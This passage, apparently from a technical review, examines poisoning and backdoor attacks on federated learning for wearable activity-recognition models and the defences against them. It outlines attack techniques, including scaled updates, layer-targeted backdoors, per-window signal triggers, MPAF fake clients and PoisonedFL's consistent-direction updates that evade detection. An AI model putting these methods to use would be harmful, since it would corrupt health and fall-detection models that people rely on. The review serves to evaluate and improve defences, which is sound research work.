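|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.03 | not tested | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Scaling up malicious updates keeps averaging from diluting them, but it also makes their values extreme, and robust aggregation rules discard extreme values. The attack still has some influence, because a trimmed mean that drops six scaled values from one end also drops six honest values from the other. This shifts the result slightly in the attacker's direction, as in the Trim attack.

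It is unclear why the backdoor succeeded on 36% of triggered windows under the trimmed mean in one experiment and 2% in the other. The learning rates differed by a factor of about ten, which may have mattered. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* found rates close to the higher figure on image data as well as activity data had shown. On one of its image datasets, backdoors succeeded on 35% to 43% of triggered inputs under the trimmed mean and on 5% to 12% under the median. The median looks safer than the trimmed mean against both backdoors and the Trim attack.

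More complex defences don't always work better. The 2025 experiment also tested GAS, which splits each update into pieces, applies a robust rule to each piece, and then averages the updates from the clients that stay closest to the results. On UCI HAR, the backdoor succeeded on 92% of triggered windows when GAS used the trimmed mean and 88% when it used the median. The error was 0.07 in both cases, so the defence's failure did not show in the accuracy figures.

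FLTrust kept the attack success rate at or below 3% on all six of Cao and colleagues' datasets. But *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a scaling attack against FLTrust had success rates between 62% and 99.9% on three image datasets with 25% malicious clients. FLTrust's low rate on UCI HAR may therefore not carry over to other models and data.

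An attacker can also avoid extreme values by changing only part of the model. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) cites work by Foroughi and colleagues, who poisoned only the few layers of a network that matter most to the backdoor. Their attack succeeded on up to 97% of triggered inputs, kept normal accuracy and got past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. Clipping updates or removing outliers would stop a client that multiplies its whole update by 30, but might not stop one that makes a few ordinary-sized changes to those layers.

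### Triggers in the sensor signal

The trigger in the HAR experiments is a pattern in computed features that no wearer could produce by moving. An attacker would need software on the device to change the features after they are computed. A trigger in the raw readings is more realistic, because it could come from software that intercepts the sensor data or perhaps from a physical movement, but it has to remain after filtering and appear clearly within a window of a few seconds.

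Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, added triggers to raw phone signals. The classifier learned only from clean data, without federated learning, and the attacker changes the signal after training, on its way to a cloud service. Researchers would more often call this an adversarial example than a backdoor. The study doesn't show whether a malicious client could plant a trigger, but it does indicate how small a change to a motion signal can mislead an activity model.

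Chathoth and Lee trained a small network to generate a different trigger for every window. The network's training rewards it for making the classifier give the attacker's label and penalises large changes to the signal. They compared it with simpler triggers, including random noise and setting some readings to zero:

| Trigger on UCI HAR | Success rate | Average change per reading |
|---|---|---|
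| Some readings set to zero | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fixed change of 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fixed change of 5 | 0.72 | 5.00 |
| Generated for each window | 0.97 | 0.09 |

The generated triggers also succeeded on 98% of windows in MotionSense, another phone dataset with six activities, and on 91% of samples in a system that identifies people by their gait, where a successful trigger could let a stranger pass as the authorised user.

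Setting readings to zero almost never worked here, whereas setting features to zero succeeded on 81% of windows in Cao and colleagues' FedAvg test. The inputs and models differed, but the contrast is consistent with how a backdoor is meant to work. Malicious clients train the model to respond to a pattern that would not affect a clean model. The attacker can then reuse one simple trigger instead of computing a new one for every window.

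A fixed trigger is easier to detect because a defender can look for the repeated pattern, but triggers that vary with the input avoid this. When Chathoth and Lee grouped windows by the classifier's internal activations, clean and triggered windows did not separate. Pruning half the classifier's weights didn't help either. Retraining the gait classifier on triggered samples raised its accuracy on the old triggers to 94%, but triggers from a newly trained generator still succeeded 87% of the time.

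Chathoth and Lee say that the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, but their algorithm adjusts the generator using a gradient that passes through the classifier, which normally requires access to its weights. The changes were small only when the generator learned from the classifier's own training data. When it learned from separate data, amounting to 10% of UCI HAR, it still succeeded on 96% of windows, but the average change rose from 0.09 to 0.74. That is larger than the random noise in the table, which fooled the classifier two thirds of the time.

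*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) studies physical triggers for systems that recognise activities by radio waves, with no sensor on the body. *Data-Free Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition Models* (Zhao and Wang, 2025) covers attacks on models pre-trained without labels. Neither is presented as a study of federated learning, but the second is relevant because federated training can start from a pre-trained model. If that model already contains a backdoor, the shared model can still respond to the trigger even when every client is honest.

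*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* combines federated training with a trigger in sensor values, for models that predict the condition of aircraft engines. It notes that research on federated backdoors has mostly used image triggers, such as a patch in the corner of a picture. Such a patch covers pixels that the model would otherwise ignore. Ordinary movement affects nearly all readings from body-worn sensors, so a trigger has to appear in readings that also record movement, and honest clients' training is more likely to interfere with it.

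## Checking updates and labels against trusted data

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median compare clients only with each other, so they can accept a malicious update that resembles the rest and exclude an honest but unusual one. A server that holds some data known to be clean can instead compare the direction of each update with one computed from the clean data, or run each client's model on that data and look for odd behaviour. Labels can also be checked, but only where someone can see the sensor readings.

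### Scoring updates by direction

In FLTrust, the server collects a small root dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would. Call the resulting update $\Delta_0$. Cao and colleagues use it to combine the clients' updates in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own, $c_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}$. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
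2. It gives each client a trust score of $\max(0, c_i)$, so an update that points away from the server's has no weight.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust score:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)}.$$

Suppose the root data give the update (4, 3) in the earlier example with five clients, where D walks with a stick and E is malicious.

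| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 0.98 | (4.5, 2.2) | 27% |
| B | (5, 3) | 0.99 | (4.3, 2.6) | 27% |
| C | (6, 3) | 0.98 | (4.5, 2.2) | 27% |
| D (honest, unusual) | (1, 6) | 0.72 | (0.8, 4.9) | 20% |
| E (malicious) | (−16, −8) | −0.98 | not used | 0% |

The model moves by (3.7, 2.9), close to the honest mean of (4, 3.5). D's update still gets a fifth of the weight, whereas Krum discarded it.

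All three steps of FLTrust matter. On handwritten digits, its error was 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 with one. When Cao and colleagues kept the negative scores, label flipping raised the error to 0.90. When they left out the rescaling, the scaling attack raised it to 0.94. A server that trained only on its root dataset had an error of 0.21, so using the clients' data lowered the error even under attack.

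On UCI HAR, with six malicious volunteers out of thirty, FLTrust's error was 0.04 without an attack, compared with 0.03 for FedAvg. FLTrust's error stayed at 0.04 under label flipping and the Krum attack, and was 0.05 under the Trim attack, the scaling attack and an adaptive attack designed against FLTrust. The scaling attack's backdoor worked on 1% of triggered windows.

The adaptive attack assumes that the attackers know every client's update and the server's. They start from the updates of the Trim attack, make small random changes to estimate which direction would push the model furthest off course, and adjust their updates accordingly. FLTrust withstood this attack on UCI HAR with up to 40% malicious clients. But the attack may not be very strong, since it raised FedAvg's error on the same data only to 0.04. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

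A malicious update can still influence the model if it partly aligns with the server's update. At an angle $\theta$ to the server's update, it has a trust score of $\cos\theta$ and a perpendicular component proportional to $\sin\theta$. The trust score multiplies this component, so ignoring the update's effect on the total weight, the perpendicular push is greatest at 45 degrees, where the trust score is still 0.71. If honest wearers differ so much that their scores average 0.3, six such attackers among thirty clients would have 37% of the weight, nearly twice their 20% share of the clients.

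A trusted direction helps with privacy noise. In the earlier example with 198 parameters, noise made honest and malicious updates almost equally far from each other. Suppose the server's update is free of noise and points exactly in the honest direction. The cosine similarity to the server's update is then about 0.07 for an honest client and −0.07 for a malicious one, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for each. About 84% of honest clients and 16% of malicious ones get a positive score, and the malicious clients' positive scores are smaller on average. If 20% of clients are malicious, they get about 2% of the total weight. A real root dataset gives only a rough direction, so the benefit would be smaller.

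### What the root dataset has to contain

Cao and colleagues drew their 100 root windows at random from the thirty volunteers' data and then removed them from the training set. The server therefore had about three windows from each client, some of which probably shared readings with that client's training windows. A company's root dataset would instead come from people who were not taking part in the training.

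They also tested root datasets in which one activity was overrepresented. The table gives FLTrust's error on UCI HAR.

| Share of root data from one activity | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (balanced) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
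| 80% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When 80% of the root data come from one activity, the server has 80 windows of that activity and about four of each of the others. The adaptive attack then raises the error from 0.07 to 0.48. Because the error is low without an attack, an operator might not notice that the root data are inadequate until someone exploits them. This imbalance could arise by accident, since recordings from an ordinary day at an office would consist largely of sitting.

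For wearables, bias is more likely to come from who the volunteers are, which Cao and colleagues didn't test. If the root data come from young, healthy employees, the server's update reflects their gait, and an update from someone who walks with a stick gets a lower trust score. Rescaling may also hurt the few people who have recorded falls. Their updates can be unusually large because the model has most to learn from their data, and FLTrust shrinks these updates to the same length as everyone else's.

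FLTrust has a proof that the model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, whatever the number of malicious clients. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the size of the root dataset, so four times as many examples would halve that part. However, the proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, and collecting more windows from the same few employees would not make the root data representative of other people.

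### Auditing how a client's model behaves

Raza and colleagues use trusted data to test the model a client sends. They assume that networks with the same design, trained on similar data, respond to the same input in similar ways internally, and that poisoning changes these responses. Their method works as follows:

1. A trusted party takes a public dataset that covers every activity, splits it into two parts and trains a reference model on the first.
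2. For each window, it records the readings, the activations (outputs) of the reference model's last convolutional layer, and the probability the model gave the correct activity.
3. It trains an auditor on the records from the first part. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where normal records lie and treats anything outside it as anomalous. It needs no examples of attacks.
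4. When a client sends its model, the server runs the second part of the dataset through it, makes the same kind of records and calculates $h$, the percentage that the auditor finds anomalous.
5. The server rejects the model if

$$h > h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|.$$

Here $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the reference model's percentages on the two parts of the dataset, and $\alpha$, which Raza and colleagues set to 1, adjusts how strict the threshold is. For activity recognition, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 20% and differed from $h_{\text{train}}$ by 10 points, so the threshold was 30%. An $h_{\text{test}}$ of 20% means that the auditor classifies a fifth of the records as anomalous even when the model is clean.

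The experiment simulated three devices, one of them malicious, and used a model of 14 activities such as writing, vacuuming and jogging. The table shows the percentage of anomalous records under data poisoning.

| Attack | Honest device 1 | Honest device 2 | Malicious device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 23.5 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Random labels and noisy readings | 23.3 | 11.5 | 94.5 |
| Swapped labels | 21.1 | 19.7 | 81.2 |
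| Noisy readings | 18.3 | 16.1 | 91.0 |

With manipulated updates, such as sign flipping, the honest devices scored about 20 and the malicious device scored between 90 and 100. The server rejected every malicious model and no honest one. The method didn't require knowing the number of attackers. Because it checks each client separately, it could in principle work even if most clients were malicious.

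These attacks were blatant, though. The label swap affected ten of the 14 activities. If the percentage rises in proportion to the number of activities swapped, each one adds about six points. Swapping two would then give about 32%, just over the threshold, and relabelling only one would give about 26% and pass. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small amounts of poison, which may add up when several attackers cooperate. A backdoor might also pass, since the trusted windows don't contain the trigger. Their threat model allows attackers to know the auditor and test their models against it, but none of the attacks they ran used this.

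The test was also easy for the honest devices, because the experiment divided the data among devices at random, except that each honest device got 40–50% fewer examples of one activity. No device's data came solely from one person with an unusual gait. The highest honest score was only 6.5 points below the threshold, and public data recorded with a different wearable, or with the wearable in a different position, could push many honest devices over it.

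### Whose data the server can use

Both of these defences require the server or a trusted party to hold some sensor data, but federated learning is meant to spare people from handing theirs over. Lim, Tanjung and colleagues (2025) say in *FedEach* that a central validation dataset is often impractical where privacy matters. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) also note in *FedRecover* that a federated server usually has no clean training dataset, although two of them had helped to develop FLTrust, which requires one.

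The privacy objection is fairly easy to answer, because the trusted data don't have to come from users. Cao and colleagues note in the FLTrust paper that Google had its own employees type on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for its word-prediction model. A wearable company could pay volunteers and film them to get the labels right. Recording 100 windows would take just over two minutes at UCI HAR's window length and overlap.

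Making the root data representative is harder. The volunteers should include people who walk with a stick and people who wear the watch loosely, and the company may need new recordings when it changes the sensor. Asking frail people to fall would be dangerous, so recordings of falls tend to come from healthy people landing on mats. But a company that sells a fall detector needs such recordings anyway to test it, and if it has them, using some as root data adds little expense.

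Someone also has to keep the trusted data clean. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or if that dataset comes from the internet. Raza and colleagues rely on the scientific community to find and remove bad examples from public datasets. Geissler and colleagues found labelling errors in six popular datasets, which suggests that the community misses some.

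### Letting clients judge each other

FedEach needs no server dataset because clients test each other's models on their own labelled windows. In the first round, every client tests every other client's model and reports the scores. The server ranks clients by their models' scores and penalises those that gave others unusually low scores. The top two become evaluators, and the server draws participants from the rest, favouring those with high scores.

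The evaluators then test the participants' models. The server accepts a model if its average F-score is above a threshold, which Lim and colleagues set at 0.7 for UCI HAR and 0.5 for two other datasets. The server then combines the accepted models with the evaluators' own. The two clients whose models are most similar to the combined model become the next evaluators.

The next table shows accuracy when 20% or 70% of clients were malicious. The comparison method uses Shapley values to estimate how much each client's update adds to the shared model's accuracy, and it needs validation data on the server.

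| Dataset | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Shapley values | FedEach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR | 20% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| UCI HAR | 70% | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| USC-HAD | 20% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| USC-HAD | 70% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| WISDM | 20% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| WISDM | 70% | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

FedEach came close to the method with server data on two datasets and beat it on the third. It was about twelve times faster, taking 309 seconds instead of 3,817 for ten rounds with 11 clients. Lim and colleagues left out results for attacker proportions between 20% and 70% because the results varied too much. This omission is worrying because an operator would want to know why a defence is less predictable with fewer attackers.

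The malicious clients only added random noise to their training data. They do not appear to have also reported false scores, which is the obvious way to attack a system that depends on clients' judgements. If 70% of clients lied, they would control the median score that the server uses to identify unfair evaluators. The penalty also applies only to scores below the median, so it would not stop attackers from overrating each other.

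An attacker who became an evaluator would gain even more. The formula for the new model adds the average of the two evaluators' models to the average of all the accepted participants' models. Assuming the server then halves the sum, each evaluator's model has a quarter of the weight. A client could behave honestly until it was chosen as an evaluator and then attack. Lim and colleagues say they have not tested attackers who change their behaviour to avoid detection.

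Two evaluators are also too few to represent a whole population. Clients in FedEach start from a shared model, so their models should suit other people better than the single-person models that Peretti and colleagues tested. But an honest model adapted to an unusual gait could still score below 0.7 on two strangers' data. An evaluator who has never recorded a fall can't test whether a model detects one. Evaluators also receive other people's individual models, which could leak information to other wearers as well as to the server.

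### Asking a language model about the labels

Mithsara and colleagues check labels before training instead of judging updates. Relabelling from nearest neighbours also checks labels, but they wanted a method that needs no large trusted dataset. Their framework cuts the signal into windows of 100 or 500 readings and sends the readings in each window to a language model with the activity label. They prompt the model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label fits, and suggest the right one if it doesn't. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning*, an earlier poster from the same group, tested the idea without giving the model any labelled examples.

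The later study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows the results on three datasets of six activities each when the models were given no examples. A correction counts as right if the model names the true activity for a label it has flagged.

| Model | False labels detected: MotionSense / HHAR / WISDM | Detected labels corrected: MotionSense / HHAR / WISDM |
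|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% / 83% / 97% | 20% / 28% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 97% / 100% | 97% / 90% / 83% |
| Gemini | 90% / 93% / 97% | 26% / 32% / 16% |

With one labelled example of each activity in the prompt, every figure was at least 93%. With three, all were 100%.

The detection figures are weak evidence that the models can spot false labels, because every window in the test had one. A program that always answered "poisoned" would also have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may have been doing nearly that, since its corrections were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from choosing randomly among the other five activities.

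The experiment couldn't measure false alarms, which would matter a great deal in practice. If 2% of labels are false and the model wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, about five in six flagged labels are actually correct. Each percentage is also based on only 30 combinations of true and false label, apparently tested once each, so a model with a perfect score could still miss up to about one false label in ten.

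Including examples in the prompt requires trusted data again, though only 18 windows for six activities. Nearest-neighbour relabelling, which used about 41,000 labelled readings per activity, matched GPT-4's perfect corrections on two datasets but reached only 63% on WISDM. It took about 0.01 seconds, while GPT-4 took between 12 and 25. At that speed, GPT-4 would take between one and two and a half hours to check an average UCI HAR volunteer's 343 windows one at a time. Newer models are probably faster and more accurate, but that wouldn't solve the privacy problem.

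The framework sends raw readings to a remote company, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. Mithsara and colleagues express the risk as $1-(1-p)^m$, where $p$ is the chance that someone intercepts one exchange and $m$ is the number of exchanges. With $p = 0.001$ and 343 windows, the risk is 29%. This counts only interception, but the company that runs the language model receives every window.

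A small language model on the phone or watch would keep the readings private, and Mithsara and colleagues suggest exploring this, along with federated use. An attacker who controls the device's software could still skip the check or change the labels after it runs, and the server would receive only the resulting update.

An on-device check could help when the software is intact and only the label is wrong, such as when a malicious wearer deliberately taps the wrong answer to a prompt. It could also catch honest mistakes, which are probably far more common than attacks.

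### Removing an attacker's past influence

Detecting an attacker doesn't repair the model. Many detection methods need updates from several rounds before they can identify a malicious client with confidence, and by then that client's updates have already altered the shared model. The server can't simply go back to an earlier version, because it doesn't know when the attack began.

The least demanding option is to exclude the attacker and continue training. This may be enough after label flipping, since Tolpegin and colleagues found that their model recovered once malicious clients stopped taking part. Backdoors may last longer because honest clients have no triggered windows to correct them. Retraining from scratch without the attacker removes the effects of both attacks, but every honest device has to repeat the training, which uses battery power and, in a private system, more of its privacy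 budget.

Federated unlearning tries to get the same result with less work. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a model, for instance because a user has asked for it, and here it is applied to the attacker's updates. *FedUP* (2025) points out that a malicious client, unlike a user who wants their data removed, can't be expected to cooperate. It describes a method that prunes selected connections in the network and needs no help from the attacker.

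FedRecover starts a new model and replays the training without the attackers, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates itself. It needs a record of every earlier shared model $w_t$ and every client's update $g_t$. When the recovered model $\hat w_t$ differs from the old one, the server corrects the stored update:

$$\hat g_t = g_t + H_t\,(\hat w_t - w_t),$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of how the client's update changes as the model changes. Because errors in these estimates can accumulate, the server asks clients for real updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

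In one test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both cut its success rate to 1% with an error of 0.07, but FedRecover required 88% less computation and communication from clients on average. Its estimated updates reuse information that clients have already sent, so only the real updates would use up more of a privacy budget.

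A newer method, FAUN, stores much less. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep only the malicious clients' last ten updates. The server averages each attacker's updates and uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby update that would do even more harm. For about ten rounds, it uses this more harmful update to cancel the attacker's influence while honest clients continue to train. The honest clients then finish training alone. The table shows their results on handwritten digits with six malicious clients out of twenty.

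| Method | Accuracy after Trim attack | Success rate of backdoor | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.4% | 99.8% | – |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 744–790 |
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 |

FedRecover took longer than full retraining here, probably because it shifts work from clients to the server. FAUN was fast and nearly as accurate as retraining, but the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to train the poisoned model for another 50 rounds with honest clients only. FAUN's printed formulas also don't match its description. In the formulas, the harmful update is the one that does the most damage when subtracted from the model, and it is then subtracted. Adding it would make more sense, so this may be a sign error.

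*Federated Unlearning for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) studies unlearning on wearable data. FedRecover's tests included activity data from smartphones, but FAUN's used only images and text. FedRecover would need little storage for a small activity model. For the linear model on UCI HAR, storing thirty clients' updates over 1,000 rounds takes about 400 megabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem, because the server has to keep individual updates, which can reveal users' labels. Secure aggregation would have hidden those updates from the server.

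Unlearning also makes it more harmful to flag an honest client by mistake. Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover still matches full retraining when the detector has wrongly flagged some honest clients, but they measured this by average error. If the flagged clients are the only people who have recorded falls, removing their updates removes the model's ability to recognise a fall.

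## How closely the experiments resemble real wearable fleets

Researchers simulated most of the attacks described so far by dividing a public dataset among a few clients on one computer. Whether the results apply to the watches people wear depends partly on whether any company trains its models with federated learning.

### What companies do with wearable data

Federated learning for wearables is an established research topic (*Federated Learning over Human-Body Communication for On-Body Edge Intelligence*, 2026), but products that use it are hard to find. Google, Apple and Samsung don't appear to have said publicly that they train activity or heart-rhythm models by federated learning on users' watches. Other makers may train models this way, and companies don't disclose all their training methods.

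Google's respiratory health study comes closest. According to Google, participants' survey answers and location history stay on their phones, and each phone sends only an encrypted summary, which is combined with other participants' summaries. This is federated analytics, which produces statistics instead of a trained model, so a dishonest participant could distort the statistics but would have no shared model to poison.

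Other projects collect the data centrally. Google's *Privacy Statement* for its health studies app lists processing on the device as one of several ways to protect privacy. In WEAR-ME, a study of metabolic health, participants had to share three months of past Fitbit data and 70 days of new data with Google, according to Android Central's *You can help Google with its latest Fitbit study on metabolic health*. Fitbit Labs, which offers experimental features, also requires users to let Google collect their data for research and product development.

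In July 2026, Samsung Health began asking users to let Samsung train AI on their health data. SamMobile (2026) reported that this covers data stored on Samsung's servers and can include human review. 9to5Google's *Samsung Health won’t delete all of your data if you opt out* quotes a Samsung statement that consent is optional. Shahid and colleagues' attack on centrally collected data fits a product like this better than any federated attack does.

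Apple uses federated learning with differential privacy, but one use it described at a 2024 workshop was training language models. Health projects such as the European CVDLINK and Canada's Digital Health and Discovery Platform apply federated methods to data held by institutions, not data on individual watches. The research system closest to a federated wearable fleet may be the one in *An LLM-Empowered Low-Resolution Vision System for On-Device Human Behavior Understanding* (2025), which ran for four weeks on 97 sensor units in older people's homes. The units can train models locally as part of a federated system, but they use depth cameras, not wearable sensors.

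There seems to be no public report of anyone poisoning a federated wearable model. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such systems are known and an operator that can't see the training data might not notice an attack. Mouri and colleagues outline a hypothetical attack on Google's phone keyboard. The malware they cite as precedent, such as Triada and Joker, shows that attackers can infect phones, not that anyone has used infected phones to poison a model.

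### The dispute over attacker numbers

Many of the experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would be 200,000 devices in a fleet of a million. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such shares are unrealistic. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients (1,000 devices in the same fleet) for data poisoning and 0.01% (100 devices) for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software.

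These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. The main argument for them is the cost of an attack. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and modify them, rent access to infected ones, or build a new network of infected devices. They would also have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could probably make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords.

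The cost argument is weaker for small fleets. A million dollars buys 40,000 phones at $25 each, which is 0.004% of a service with a billion users but 4% of a fleet of a million. Watches usually cost more than $25, but 100 would still be affordable. The same percentage limit therefore can't apply to both a phone keyboard and a specialist fall detector.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic attacker shares. Their figures for accuracy don't fully support this:

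| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Colour photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning did little harm, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by up to ten points. Elsewhere, the paper calls a drop from 85% to 78–82% significant for a real service. Another passage gives different losses for handwritten characters, about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning. With the default client numbers, 0.01% is less than one client on the other two datasets, so it is unclear how the experiment represented that share.

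The accuracy figures are also the highest the model reached in any round, so they may not reflect the damage from an attack. With plain averaging, one client that sends an enormous update can stop all further learning. The model may reach its best accuracy before the server first selects such a client and be useless afterwards. An operator with clean test data could go back to the earlier version, but a service that keeps training would face the same problem again.

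A round is more likely to include an attacker when it has more clients. The experiments selected 25 to 50 clients per round, so with 0.01% malicious clients, at most about one round in 200 would include an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real systems can select up to 5,000. With the same share of malicious clients, or 100 watches in a fleet of a million, about 39% of rounds that size would include at least one.

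The case is much stronger when the server clips each update, limiting its length. With up to 1% malicious clients, clipping kept the loss below one point on all three datasets. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, it kept the loss below five points, while there was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also prevented most of the harm from data poisoning.

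These results cover only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite strong defences. One attacker among 1,000 watches is exactly at their limit of 0.1%, yet in the earlier example of a rare activity, that attacker supplied a sixth of all fall windows. Their finding that plain averaging survives data poisoning therefore doesn't show that a model trained this way would still detect falls.

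### Fake clients and infected devices

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker needn't compromise anyone's device. It can run many simulated phones on one computer and register each as a client. These fake clients have no real data and know nothing about other clients, but the server sends them the shared model $w_t$ whenever it selects them. Each one sends the update

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

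where $w'$ is a deliberately bad model, such as one with random parameters, and $\lambda$ makes the update large. The target stays the same throughout training, so the attack keeps pulling the shared model towards $w'$.

With 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing on all three datasets tested. Against the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy on shopping records by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. Clipping helped, but on clothing images, with 100 fake clients and the trimmed mean, no clipping limit kept accuracy above 0.68, compared with 0.85 without an attack.

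This is consistent with the finding that clipping works when attackers control 1% of clients. Cao and Gong used 10%, and they argue that fake clients make that share feasible. *Fake or Compromised?* likewise places their attack at the simplest end of its range, with the least demanding requirements for the attacker.

A later attack, PoisonedFL, is designed to make fake clients effective against stronger defences. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that the updates in older attacks partly cancel each other out over successive rounds. Against the trimmed mean, more than 35% of the parameters in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next. PoisonedFL instead pushes the shared model in the same randomly chosen direction every round. It also makes its updates smaller if they seem to be having no effect on the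 model.

Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences, including FLTrust, and often reduced models to random guessing. They tried detecting fake clients by the unchanging signs of their updates, but the attack could evade detection by flipping a few signs at random in each round. A defence that clips updates or removes outliers can therefore fail over many rounds even if it limits the damage in each one.

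Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated fake clients but left them out. They assume that real services can keep out fake accounts, and say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before deploying federated learning. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well those checks work.

Mouri and colleagues accept that checks could expose fake clients, so they propose infecting real devices with malware instead. Their XFED attack needs no communication between infected devices, but their main tests still assume that about a fifth of clients are malicious. Removing the need for coordination makes 200,000 infected devices easier to manage, but infecting that many is just as hard.

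### What device attestation can check

Device attestation is a way for a phone or watch to prove to a server that it is a genuine device running approved software. The proof is usually a cryptographic signature that depends on a secret key in the hardware. Its value depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Likely effect of attestation |
|---|---|
| Simulated devices | Blocks most of them, if the key can't be copied from real hardware |
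| Bought devices with altered software | Blocks many, because the alteration is what the check looks for |
| Malware on someone's device | Blocks some, depending on whether the malware changes anything the check covers |
| A malicious official software update | No effect, because the maker has approved the software |
| A wearer who gives wrong labels | No effect, because the device and software are genuine |

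Attestation would therefore be a serious obstacle to MPAF and PoisonedFL, which depend on cheap clients. Replacing 100,000 simulated phones with real ones would cost $2.5 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 each, and the attacker would still have to alter the phones' software unnoticed. Attestation is less likely to stop XFED, because malware may be able to interfere with an approved app while it runs.

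Attestation does nothing to stop label flipping, although it requires each attacker to have a real device. Many watches also send their readings to a phone. If the phone does the training, attesting the phone doesn't prove that the readings came from a watch on someone's wrist.

### How the test conditions affect the results

Experiments with few clients overstate the power of a single attacker. One volunteer in UCI HAR has about 3% of the weight, and the malicious device in Raza and colleagues' three-device test had about a third, while one watch in a fleet of a million has almost none. Results for a given share of attackers apply better to real fleets, because with plain averaging six clients out of thirty have the same combined weight as 200,000 out of a million.

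In the experiments on UCI HAR, every client took part in every round, so each attacker could influence all 1,000 rounds. If a server instead picks 1,000 watches out of a million each time, a given watch joins about one round in 1,000, and honest clients can repair the damage in between. Full participation therefore exaggerates what a few malicious devices can do. The participation rate matters less when there are many attackers. Cao and Gong found that selecting anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients made little difference to how well MPAF worked.

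Full participation protects robust aggregation rules from rounds that happen to include too many attackers. Random selection produces such rounds mainly when few devices take part. If 20% of a large fleet is malicious, a randomly selected round of 1,000 devices will nearly always have between 160 and 240 attackers, far from a majority. Real participation may not be random, though. *Federated Learning over Human-Body Communication for On-Body Edge Intelligence* describes how posture and movement affect whether devices that communicate through the body can send an update. A server could therefore receive fewer honest updates from people who move in certain ways.

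Attackers can set precomputed features to combinations that no movement would produce, which makes optimised poison and feature-based triggers look stronger than attacks on raw readings. But precomputed features also let researchers use linear models, which may be less vulnerable than deep networks to altered updates, so tests on features may underestimate the harm to a modern watch.

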